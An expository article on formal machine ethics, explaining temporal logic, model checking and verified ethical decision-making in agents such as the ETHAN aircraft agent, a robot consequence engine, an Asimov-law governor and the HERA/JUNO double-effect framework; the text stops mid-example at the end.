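# Machine Ethics in Temporal Logic: Formal Frameworks, Model Checking and Their Limits

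## What can temporal logic and model checking do for machine ethics?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a computational system's own decisions meet ethical requirements. It is narrower than AI ethics, which also covers how people design, deploy and use such systems. Researchers draw the requirements from very different sources. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists Kant's categorical imperative, utilitarian calculations, the laws of war, the British Highway Code and surveys of the general public, among others. Some researchers write the requirements as formulas of temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about how events unfold over time. A program can then check automatically whether a system's behaviour satisfies the formulas, or search for behaviour that does.

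In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right sum because its programmers made it do so, without any internal representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles, applies them to the situation at hand and works out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, since full ones might never exist.

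Dennis and Slavkovik argue in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018) that implicit ethical agents are clearly better than explicit ones where developers can build them, because the developers can examine the moral choices in advance and give assurances about what the machine will do. The machine has to weigh ethical considerations itself, at runtime, only when the setting is too complex or unpredictable for that. Dennis and Fisher point out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) that such a machine is still not a full moral agent, so the people who develop or deploy it have to make sure that its reasoning is sound, and they need a way to check it. Temporal logic is useful for both kinds of machine, because engineers can check a finished design against a formula before release, and a running agent can evaluate its options against the same formula.

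### Why a logic of time

Suppose a hospital robot must never sound its horn near an operating theatre, must eventually deliver the blood it carries, and must stay put until the person in front of it has moved. Nobody can tell from a snapshot of the ward whether the robot has met these requirements. The same is true of ordinary instructions. In an example from *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a robot has to survey every room periodically, recharge between rounds, take a dirty cup to the kitchen whenever it finds one, and stay off the epoxy floor throughout.

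The logic for such statements began in philosophy, where Arthur Prior invented tense logic largely to treat old puzzles about determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* entry. Computer scientists later adopted linear temporal logic (LTL) to specify how concurrent programs should behave. LTL describes infinite sequences of states, which suits a server that never shuts down. For tasks that end, such as a robot's delivery round, there is a variant called LTLf that describes finite sequences. Its standard account is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

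### States, actions, plans and traces

The hospital robot example comes from *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), whose model is simple enough to work through by hand. The model is built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as *blocked* (someone is in the robot's way) or *destination* (the robot has arrived). A state is the set of atomic propositions that are true at one moment.

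Actions turn one state into the next. The action *move* makes *destination* true if *blocked* is false. The action *ask* gets the person to step aside, so it makes *blocked* false, but it also makes *delayed* true. The action *horn* sounds an air-horn, which also makes *blocked* false, but it makes *annoyed* true and, near the operating theatre, *dangerous* too. Any proposition that an action does not affect keeps its truth value.

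A plan is a finite sequence of actions chosen in advance from a known starting state. A trace is the sequence of states and actions that one run produces; Grandi and colleagues call it a history. Since the actions here have fixed effects and nobody else interferes, each plan yields exactly one trace. Starting from a state in which only *blocked* is true, the plan "ask, then move" gives three states:

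{blocked} → *ask* → {delayed} → *move* → {delayed, destination}

The proposition *delayed* stays true to the end because no action removes it, so it works as a small memory. A designer could in principle record all relevant history this way and judge only the final state, but each extra proposition doubles the number of possible states, and someone has to foresee every fact worth recording. Temporal operators make most of this record-keeping unnecessary.

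### The language of LTLf

A formula of LTLf is an atomic proposition *p*, or a compound of the form ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ"), X φ ("next φ") or φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"), where φ and ψ are themselves formulas. Other connectives, such as "or" and "if … then" (→), follow from these, and ⊤ stands for a formula that is always true. Number the positions of a trace 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the last. The temporal clauses are then:

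- *p* holds at position *i* if *p* belongs to the state at *i*.
- X φ holds at *i* if *i* is not the last position and φ holds at *i* + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at *i* if there is a position *j*, at *i* or later, where ψ holds, and φ holds at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*.

Negation and conjunction have their usual meaning at each position. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

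Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. "Eventually φ" is F φ = ⊤ U φ. Since ⊤ holds everywhere, this requires only that φ hold at some position from now on. "Always φ" is G φ = ¬F¬φ, which means that φ is never false from now on. In the planning literature, Grandi and colleagues mistakenly print G φ as ¬(⊤ U φ), which means that φ never holds, and *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) repeats the error. The worked examples in both papers follow the standard meaning.

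Small details of these clauses can matter ethically. "Until" is strong: φ U ψ fails if ψ never happens, so a robot that waits forever behind a person who never moves has violated "stay put until the person has moved". If endless waiting is acceptable, the formula should be (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. "Next" raises a similar question at the end of a trace. Suppose that in cold weather the robot must close an outside door immediately after opening it. If the plan stops at the moment the door opens, X is false because no next position exists, and the robot has violated the rule. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) also defines a weak "next", ¬X¬φ, which is automatically true at the last position, so with that operator the robot has not violated the rule. Whoever writes the formula has to decide whether a duty counts as violated if the trace ends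 before it is fulfilled.

Nested operators also behave differently on finite traces. On an infinite trace, FG φ means that φ holds forever from some point on. On a finite trace, it means only that φ holds in the last state, since that state can itself be the starting point. De Giacomo and Vardi show that GF φ, which on infinite traces means that φ keeps recurring, is equivalent to FG φ on finite traces.

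Grandi, Lorini and Parker apply this reduction to the example of a childcare robot that shares toys between two children. Each child should end up with at least one toy, and both with the same number, so these values have the form FG φ. Nobody may ever take a toy from someone else, so that value has the form G φ. The first form is much less strict than the second. A robot that leaves one child with no toys all afternoon and evens out the numbers in the last step still fully satisfies equality.

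LTL and LTLf are linear logics, which describe single traces. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic (CTL) describe the tree of all futures open from a state, with the quantifiers A ("on every path") and E ("on some path"). In CTL, AG EF *stopped* means that from every state the robot can reach, it can still reach a state in which it has stopped. No linear formula can express this, because linear formulas describe the run that happens and cannot refer to other possible runs. De Giacomo and Vardi give a simpler example, in which LTLf can express that an action never occurs without its precondition, but not that the action is available whenever the precondition holds. This limitation matters little for a plan with a known start and predictable effects, since such a plan has only one future. Branching logics become more useful when sensors and actuators are unreliable.

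### Two formulas on one trace

We can place two requirements on the plan "ask, then move". The first is that the robot does not move until the way is clear. To express this, the language needs a way to mention actions, so we use an atomic formula from Grandi, Lorini and Parker that is true at a position if the agent performs a certain action there. With only one robot, we can write this formula as do(move), and the requirement becomes ¬do(move) U ¬blocked. The second requirement is one of the robot's goals in the hospital example, to arrive without a delay, which we write as F(destination ∧ ¬delayed).

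| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | blocked | delayed | delayed, destination |
| Action performed here | ask | move | none |
| ¬do(move) | true | false | true |
| ¬blocked | false | true | true |
| **¬do(move) U ¬blocked** | true | true | true |
| destination ∧ ¬delayed | false | false | false |
| **F(destination ∧ ¬delayed)** | false | false | false |

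The first formula requires a position where the way is clear, with no move at any earlier position. The way is clear at position 1 but not at position 0, where *blocked* is true. Position 0 is therefore the only earlier position, and there the robot asks and does not move, so the trace satisfies the formula. The robot may move at position 1 because "until" constrains only what comes before the way is clear. The plan "move, ask, move" would fail because the robot would move at position 0, with the person still in front of it.

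The second formula is true if *destination* is true and *delayed* is false at one or more positions. The robot has not arrived at positions 0 and 1, and it has arrived at position 2 but *delayed* is true there, so the formula is false on this trace. The plan "horn, then move" would satisfy the formula, but it would annoy someone, so choosing between the two plans requires some ranking of the values at stake.

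### Checking a trace, checking a system, finding a plan

A program can evaluate a formula on a given trace by filling in a similar table, with one row for each part of the formula. It goes from the smallest part to the largest and fills in each row backwards from the last position. The number of cells is the number of parts times the number of positions. This kind of work takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If it grows with the square, doubling the input's length quadruples the time. Grandi and colleagues prove that generating a plan's trace, checking formulas on it and comparing two plans by the values they satisfy all take polynomial time.

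Model checking is an algorithmic test of whether every possible run of a modelled system satisfies a formula. Runs can differ because the system's inputs vary or because people around it act unpredictably, and ordinary testing samples only some of them. The usual method for LTL is to negate the formula, translate the negation into an automaton (a simple abstract machine that accepts exactly the traces violating the original formula), combine the automaton with the model, and search the combination for a run that both allow. Any such run is a counterexample that engineers can study, and if there is none, the property holds of the model. Dennis and Slavkovik report that machine ethics researchers mostly apply the technique to the component that makes the decisions, presenting it with every combination of incoming information and checking its choice each time. Dennis and colleagues verified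 an agent for an uncrewed aircraft in this way.

Model checking for LTL is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody knows of such a method for PSPACE. However, PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and lecture notes from RWTH Aachen give a running time that is linear in the size of the model and exponential only in the length of the formula. Ethical requirements tend to be short, but models can be very large, since thirty yes-or-no propositions already allow more than a billion states.

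Bansal and colleagues prove that LTLf model checking is PSPACE-complete for systems that terminate but EXPSPACE-complete for systems that run forever, so in the worst case the memory needed for non-terminating systems may grow exponentially. The difference arises because a finite-trace formula has no direct meaning on an infinite run, so researchers count the run as satisfying the formula if some finite prefix of it does. This convention is reasonable for "eventually deliver the blood" but useless for "never cause harm", because a run whose first state is harmless satisfies the formula even if it causes harm later. A permanent prohibition on a machine that never shuts down therefore calls for ordinary LTL.

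To find a plan that satisfies a formula, a program must produce behaviour as well as check it. De Giacomo and Vardi show how to express this task in logic. Formulas describe the initial state, the preconditions and effects of each action, the rule that exactly one action happens at each step, and the goal. A plan exists if and only if some finite trace satisfies all of them together. Grandi and colleagues prove that two problems in ethical planning are PSPACE-complete: deciding whether any plan satisfies all of an agent's values, and deciding whether a given plan has a better alternative of limited length. They show that polynomial memory is enough for the second problem because a program can compare the possible plans with the given plan one at a time, discarding each before generating the next, so it never stores more than two. The search can still take a long time, since four actions (ask,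 horn, move and do nothing) over twenty steps give about 1.1 trillion plans.

A robot can explain with little computation why its plan is better than a proposed alternative, but showing that no better plan exists may take more computation than is practical. Grandi and colleagues accept that real applications may often be unable to guarantee a best plan. Sometimes no plan satisfies the whole specification, so Tumova and colleagues separate the problem of finding behaviour that satisfies a formula from that of finding behaviour that satisfies it as fully as possible.

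All of these tasks require the right formula, because a checker given a mistranslated requirement will check the wrong property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies writing the right formula as now the main bottleneck for agents built on large language models. The review defines a safe plan as above, as one whose finite trace satisfies a temporal formula, so the logic applies to these newer systems without change. But on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations from natural language into PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

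### Where the frameworks part ways

Frameworks that share this machinery still differ in what they evaluate. Some evaluate individual actions. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, describes work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Other frameworks evaluate states. The equality value, for example, depends only on who holds which toys at the end. A temporal formula can also evaluate the whole trace, and some wrongs are visible only at that level. It is not objectionable for a robot to ask one visitor to step aside, but it may be if the robot does so forty times an hour on the same ward.

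A framework can also either check actions after they are proposed or build ethics into planning. An ethical governor does the former, from outside the system that proposes actions. In the design by Ronald Arkin and colleagues for automated targeting, which Dennis and Slavkovik describe, a separate module intercepts any proposed use of lethal force and tests it against prohibitions and obligations. Such a module can be small, which makes it well suited to model checking, but it can choose only among the options it receives. Grandi and colleagues instead build ethics into planning by making an agent's values the standard by which it searches for plans. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) does so for choices with uncertain outcomes, using the example of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. A planner of this sort can find an acceptable option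 that nobody had proposed, but it must do all the computation the search requires, and any assurance about its conduct has to cover the planner as well as the values.

Finally, a framework can filter options or rank them. Arkin's governor filters them by vetoing any action that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled. The HERA system does either, depending on the moral theory its user selects. Under utilitarianism it picks the available action with the highest overall utility, and under Kant's categorical imperative it vetoes actions that fail the test. A filter may reject every option, so designers need to decide in advance what the machine does in that case. A ranking always leaves at least one option, even when all of them are bad. Dennis and colleagues chose ranking for their aircraft agent because it may have no harmless plan in an emergency.

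## How can an agent's ethical choices be checked against a stated policy?

A ranking of options is only useful if the program applies it. Over the past decade or so, the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, working with Marija Slavkovik, Matt Webster, Alan Winfield and others, have built agents that choose actions according to a written ethical policy, and have used model checking to find out whether the agents ever depart from it. They began with the certification of uncrewed aircraft. Regulators assume that a licensed human pilot will break the Rules of the Air to save a life, but the maker of an autonomous aircraft has to program it to do so and then produce evidence that this works.

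Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent called ETHAN for this purpose. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), they show that it chooses, "to the best of its beliefs", the most ethical plan available. Their earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), describes the prototype in detail.

### The ETHAN agent and its policy

ETHAN is a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions based on explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the aircraft and the surroundings, and they may be wrong. Its desires are long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is actively pursuing. A programmer writes a BDI agent's plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger (such as a new goal), a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs) and a body (the steps to carry out).

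ETHAN does no ethical reasoning in normal flight. Dennis and colleagues assume that its ordinary plans are ethical because engineers have already verified them against the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning starts when no plan applies or all the available plans have failed. ETHAN then requests new plans from an external planner, which labels each one with the ethical principles it risks violating. ETHAN tries the least unethical plan first. If that fails, it moves on to the next, without repeating a plan for the same goal.

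Dennis and Fisher restate the definitions behind this choice. An ethical principle Eφ, where φ is a formula of propositional logic, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ orders them by how bad it is to violate them. The order is total, so any two principles can be compared, though they may tie. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no more unethical than violating φ₂, so the principles that are least bad to violate are at the top. Every policy also includes a dummy principle, Eφ₀, which is always satisfied and ranks above all the others, so that any real violation counts as worse than none.

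The aircraft's general policy has four principles, from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself and do not damage property. These principles are too general to determine which actions the agent should avoid. Moving ten metres to the left might injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. ETHAN therefore uses context-specific rules of the form E(c, φ, i), where c is a phase of flight, such as landing, φ is a concrete requirement whose breach in that phase violates a general principle, and i is a rank, with larger numbers for worse violations.

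The principles concern the foreseen outcomes of a plan and contain no temporal operators. Temporal logic is needed only for the statements about ETHAN that the model checker tests.

### Choosing where to land

In one scenario from the 2013 paper, the aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner returns three plans:

| Plan | Rank 5 | Rank 4 | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
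|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | | critical infrastructure | objects on the ground | 500-foot rule | own aircraft |
| Field with people | people | | | 500-foot rule | |
| Empty public road | | critical infrastructure | | 500-foot rule | |

The 500-foot rule is a legal limit on low flying, so the policy ranks a law alongside the ethical principles and lets the agent break it for a good enough reason.

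ETHAN compares two plans lexicographically, by the highest rank at which their number of violations differs. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical, whatever happens at lower ranks. One plan is therefore more ethical than another if the second plan's worst violation outranks every violation in the first.

Only the plan to land in the field with people has a violation at rank 5, so it is the worst of the three. The other two plans tie at rank 4, with one violation each. At rank 3, the field with power lines has one violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road. If the plans were compared by total violations instead, the road and the field with people would be tied with two each. The ordering counts how many principles a plan violates at each rank but ignores how badly or how often it violates each one, which matters later for repeated violations.

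Even this short rule is easy to misstate. In the 2021 slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis writes that if two plans' worst violations are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. Read literally, this tie-break can rank plans differently from the 2013 definition, so a checker has to use one or the other. Suppose one plan has two violations at rank 4, and another has one at rank 4 and three at rank 1. The second is better under the 2013 definition because it has fewer violations at rank 4, but the first is better under the slide's wording because it has fewer in total.

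### How the model checker explores the agent

ETHAN runs inside a framework called MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages). Its two main parts are a toolkit for writing interpreters for agent languages in Java and AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which adapts an existing model checker for Java programs. AJPF runs the agent's own program in a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take a different branch. This avoids the usual step of translating the program into a separate modelling language, which can introduce errors.

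The branches come mainly from what the agent perceives. An agent in Dennis's slides has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. It can receive four combinations of information, including one with both a path and an obstacle, where both rules apply. AJPF supplies one combination and runs the agent until it finishes or reaches a state that has already been checked. It then goes back to the last perception and supplies another, until it has covered them all. The engineer can then establish that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle, but not that the brakes work.

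AJPF's specification language is LTL with extra operators for mental states, such as B for "the agent believes". The main property of ETHAN is that it chooses a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse, or at least as bad. For a principle φ, let L be the list of all principles at least as serious as φ. The formula is:

G(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

Here *concern(φ)* means that the selected plan violates φ, and *others_violate(L)* means that every plan not yet tried violates something on the list.

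Dennis and colleagues checked four such formulas in a scenario where another aircraft approaches head-on. ETHAN turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks only the turn-right rule, at rank 2. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, at rank 4. An emergency landing carries the same risk and also violates two lesser principles. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan might succeed or fail. All four formulas held. The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per formula on a desktop computer.

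The four formulas do not capture the whole ordering, however. Suppose that turning left has failed and a faulty agent prefers the emergency landing to returning to base. The landing is the worse plan, but all four formulas would still be true, because returning to base also violates a rank 4 principle that is on every list L. The paper notes that further formulas of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore look at which formulas the checker tested.

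The source of the lists also matters. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a crewed aircraft. It turns left, as the ranks in the paper's text require, but the code printed in the paper reverses those ranks. If larger numbers still meant worse violations, an agent that followed the code would go straight on. A checker would catch this mistake only if somebody had written the formulas from the intended ranking instead of copying the ranking from the program.

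The later aircraft work covers more possibilities, and Dennis lists three approaches. The first uses anonymous plans and tries every combination of violated principles, which tests the ordering itself. The second fixes the plans and their consequences but varies which plans are available. The third, as with the intruder, varies whether the plans succeed. Dennis and Fisher describe the second approach for an emergency landing with four possible sites: a field with power lines, a field with people, a public road and an empty field. The checker confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. This tests the policy as well as the program, because a person can judge whether each result is the one they wanted.

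### A consequence engine for small robots

ETHAN receives its plans with the ethical labels attached. Winfield and colleagues had meanwhile built a robot that works out the consequences of its actions itself. Its consequence engine simulates each available action, predicts what will happen to the robot and to any people nearby, and rules out all but the most acceptable actions. They tested it on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck had to reach a target while one or two others, standing in for humans, headed for a hole. The "humans" were programmed to avoid collisions, so the robot could save them by driving into their path. It succeeded in every run with one "human", but when there were two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

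That robot scored each action by a weighted sum of factors such as its distance from the goal and the danger to each "human". In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine for AJPF and replaced the sum with a filter. Each outcome has a severity, for example 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The engine first keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for robots. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. Under this filter, no benefit to the robot can offset harm to a human, whatever the severity values are, whereas a weighted sum guarantees this only if the designer picks suitable weights.

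The first test placed the robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. It could prove that if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, that human does not fall into the hole.

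To find out how often the rescue fails, Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell into the hole, and human 2 fell in with probability 0.71875. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, where the hole blocked its way to human 2, so the difference had nothing to do with ethics. The model robot always saved at least one person and saved both about 28% of the time. In the experiments, the physical robots saved at least one person 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Because the grid was much cruder than the real arena and its humans moved differently, PRISM's exact results for the grid are a poor estimate of what the e-pucks would do.

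The second test dropped the grid and checked the engine alone. The engine had to choose among four abstract actions, each with any combination of four possible outcomes: a human in the hole, a robot in the hole, a human in a collision and a robot in a collision. That gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sets of predictions, and AJPF covered them all. It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. If the selected action is predicted to put the robot in the hole, every alternative is predicted either to do so too or to lead to a human falling or colliding with something. These results hold in any environment, because they depend only on the predictions the engine receives.

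Because the engine gives humans strict priority over robots, it cannot allow a robot to come slightly too close to a person to avoid the robot's own destruction, although many people would accept that. It also simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless step now will leave the robot with only harmful options later.

### A governor based on Asimov's laws

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), built a governor that, unlike Arkin's, can add its own options. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes tasks and the part that turns a task into movements. If every proposed task would leave a human too close to danger, a planner generates three more, each sending the robot to a different point on the human's path. A simulator predicts the results, and a BDI program selects a task.

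The researchers used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test code of ethics, while acknowledging the laws' shortcomings. A robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Following that order, the program compares tasks first by how close they leave the human to danger, then by how close they bring the robot to the place it was told to go, and finally by how close they leave the robot to danger. It breaks any remaining tie by walking distance or waiting time. In one trial, a NAO robot (a small humanoid) was ordered to go to a dangerous object while a second robot, playing the human, walked towards the same object. The first robot stepped in to stop the "human" and then carried on to the object as ordered.

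For the verification, the researchers replaced the simulator with an environment that returned every possible set of preferences. For each pair of tasks and each law, the first task could be better, the second could be better, or neither. Writing *t* ≺ *u* for "*t* is better than *u*", the property for the second law is:

G(B current(t₁) ∧ t₂ ≺_order t₁ → t₁ ≺_human t₂)

If the robot chooses task 1 even though task 2 would follow its orders more closely, task 1 must be safer for the human.

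| Law | If the robot selects task 1 … | Two tasks (1,192 states) | Three tasks (1,708,076 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | task 2 is no safer for the human | 43 s | 64 h 10 min |
| Second | and task 2 follows orders more closely, then task 2 is worse for the human | 48 s | 72 h 33 min |
| Third | and task 2 is safer for the robot, then task 2 is worse for the human or for obedience | 52 s | 76 h 19 min |

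Adding a third task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400. Two tasks form one pair, so the three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations of preferences. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations before any tie-breaks. The first attempt at three tasks was even larger, and the researchers stopped it after a week. Many of its combinations were impossible in practice, such as preferring task 1 to task 2, task 2 to task 3, and task 3 to task 1. Such a cycle has no best task, so the program selects nothing. Another property, that the robot eventually selects some task, therefore quickly failed.

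The times in the last column come from a second attempt, which assumed that preferences never form cycles. Under that assumption, the robot provably always selects a task. Bremner and colleagues support the assumption with informal proofs about distances in space, and note that a monitor could check for violations of it while the robot is running.

The model checking covered three tasks, which was considered enough because the planner generates three. In the rescue trials, however, the program chose among five, because it also considered the two objects that the robot could walk to. Since preferences do not form cycles, it may well be possible to show that the result extends to any number of tasks, but model checking did not show this.

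### What the proofs assume

In all these studies the researchers verified the component that makes the decision and assumed that its input was correct. The labels on ETHAN's plans came from stand-in planners that the researchers wrote by hand for each scenario. If a planner labelled a crowded field as empty, ETHAN would land there, and every formula above would remain true, because the formulas refer to what the agent believes about its plans. The Asimov governor relies on a simulator that models a person as walking in a straight line towards an object, without knowing which objects are dangerous. In the trials its timing was sometimes wrong, and the robot reached the "human" from the side instead of head-on. It still prevented the accident, partly because it revised its choice about once a second.

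Some of the assumptions are numerical thresholds that reflect ethical choices. The governor treats two tasks as equally safe if both keep the human beyond a threshold distance from danger (1.5 metres in most of the trials). Raising the threshold for the robot's own safety would make it more likely to protect itself. The proofs assume the result of each comparison, so they hold for any threshold, even a poorly chosen one.

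ETHAN's policy also assumes that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time and that its designers know all the contexts in advance. If two contexts overlap, and one ranks φ₂ above φ₁ while the other ranks φ₃ above φ₁, the policy doesn't determine whether φ₂ or φ₃ is more serious. The order is then no longer total, so the agent may be unable to choose between two plans.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, propose that separate modules gather evidence about safety, privacy and other concerns, and that a small "ethical arbiter" weigh it. Engineers could then verify the arbiter by model checking and test the accuracy of each of the other modules by whatever method suits it. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves open the harder problem of gathering the evidence. Dennis and Fisher observe that existing systems either gathered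 evidence in very simple ways or relied on someone to supply it, and that a simulator which predicts collisions may be little help in judging whether a robot is intruding on a family's privacy. None of these proofs establishes that the policy is the right one.

### Checking a team of people and drones

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies model checking to a much larger system, two teams of people and drones searching a disaster area. The model has eleven agents: three drones, five human commanders, two planning programs and the environment. The checker, MCMAS, is designed for systems of several agents. Its formulas use branching-time logic with operators for what each agent knows.

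When a drone faces a dilemma, such as where to land after losing contact with its base, the model assigns a number to the consequence of each action. A utilitarian principle permits only an action with the highest number, while a "do no harm" principle permits any action whose number is not negative, though there may be no such action. Other formulas concern human control, such as one that lets a commander take manual control of a drone only if it is neither avoiding a collision nor running out of battery.

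MCMAS checked 31 formulas in 9.521 seconds on a model with about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, while AJPF took days to check the Asimov governor, which had fewer than two million. These times are little evidence of which tool is better, because the tools work differently and check different things. MCMAS represents huge sets of states by compact formulas and handles each set as a whole, whereas AJPF visits states one at a time and runs the agent's program to get from one to the next. The MCMAS model is a design, with one consequence per action and every value fixed in advance, and somebody would still have to program drones that conform to it. For ETHAN, AJPF checked the program itself. The Asimov governor falls between these two cases, because its decision rules were written in Python and the researchers' software translated them automatically into a form that AJPF could run.

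## How can ethical theories written for single actions judge whole plans?

ETHAN and the Asimov governor follow rankings their designers wrote for the job. Designers can instead give a machine a general theory from moral philosophy, such as utilitarianism, and have it derive a verdict for each situation. Machine ethicists have usually written these theories as tests for a single action, whereas a planner produces a sequence of actions. Applying a utilitarian test to each action in turn would forbid a robot from making things slightly worse now, even when it has to do so to make them much better later.

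### One choice in HERA

The HERA system (short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) applies its moral theories to one choice at a time. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, define its model of a choice, to which later versions add background facts. The model then has six parts:

- the actions available to the agent
- background facts, such as whether there is a fire
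- the possible consequences
- mechanisms, one for each consequence, which give the conditions under which it comes about
- utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each action or consequence is
- intentions, which list the consequences the agent aims at with each action.

Once the agent has chosen, the mechanisms determine every consequence. They may not be circular, so no consequence can depend on itself.

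Some theories also depend on what caused what, which HERA determines with a but-for test. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both are true and the second would have been false had the first been false. The program checks this by setting the first to false, ignoring its mechanism if it has one, and recalculating the rest.

This simple test misses harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose an overloaded boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest one into the sea. He drowns whether or not they throw him overboard, so doing so is not a but-for cause of his death. Lindner and colleagues mention that the philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern has more elaborate definitions of causation, which HERA does not use.

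The utilitarian rule, which permits only the options with the highest total utility, needs no causation. The principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, is more demanding about how the good comes about. In HERA, an action is permissible under this principle if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
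4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The consequences have a positive total utility.

The two theories disagree about a care robot that lies to the elderly Mr Smith, telling him it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the robot, exercises and becomes healthier. The utilitarian rule permits the lie, because his false belief counts as −1 and his better health as +5. Double effect forbids it under condition 4, because he would not have exercised without the false belief. Double effect does permit throwing the man off the boat, because his death does not count as something the crew caused.

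### The smart home that would not evacuate

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built HERA into an agent called JUNO, whose utilities and goals can change with the context. Dennis and Fisher describe a problem they met while developing it, in which a smart home can switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. When it is dark and there is a fire, the system should do both, but under the principle of double effect it would not do both.

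The published model, a simplified version of the one they built, has these mechanisms:

- *lights_on* := *turn_lights_on*
- *people_can_see* := *lights_on* ∨ *daylight*
- *people_leave_house* := *evacuation_attempt* ∧ *people_can_see*
- *people_are_safe* := *people_leave_house* ∨ ¬*danger_in_house*

*lights_on* has a utility of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and *people_are_safe* has a utility of +10. The intended consequence of switching on the lights is *lights_on*, and the intended consequence of the evacuation attempt is *people_leave_house*. The model includes neither the cause of danger nor any other utilities, so we can assume that fire causes danger and that the remaining utilities are 0.

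Dennis and Fisher attribute this result to condition 4. If we force *lights_on* to be false, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. The lights are therefore a bad consequence that causes a good one. Dennis and Fisher had not noticed that the principle would classify the lights this way, and they argue that many others would have missed it too. They conclude that stakeholders' approval of a model does not guarantee that it is correct.

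The conditions on intention also fail. Condition 2 fails because the agent intends *lights_on*, which has negative utility. Condition 3 fails because the other intended consequence, *people_leave_house*, has a utility of 0, and the good outcome, safety, is not listed as an intention.

The JUNO developers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate consequence of the lights being on. We can test this by adding *resources_used* := *lights_on*, moving the −1 to *resources_used* and giving *lights_on* a utility of 0:

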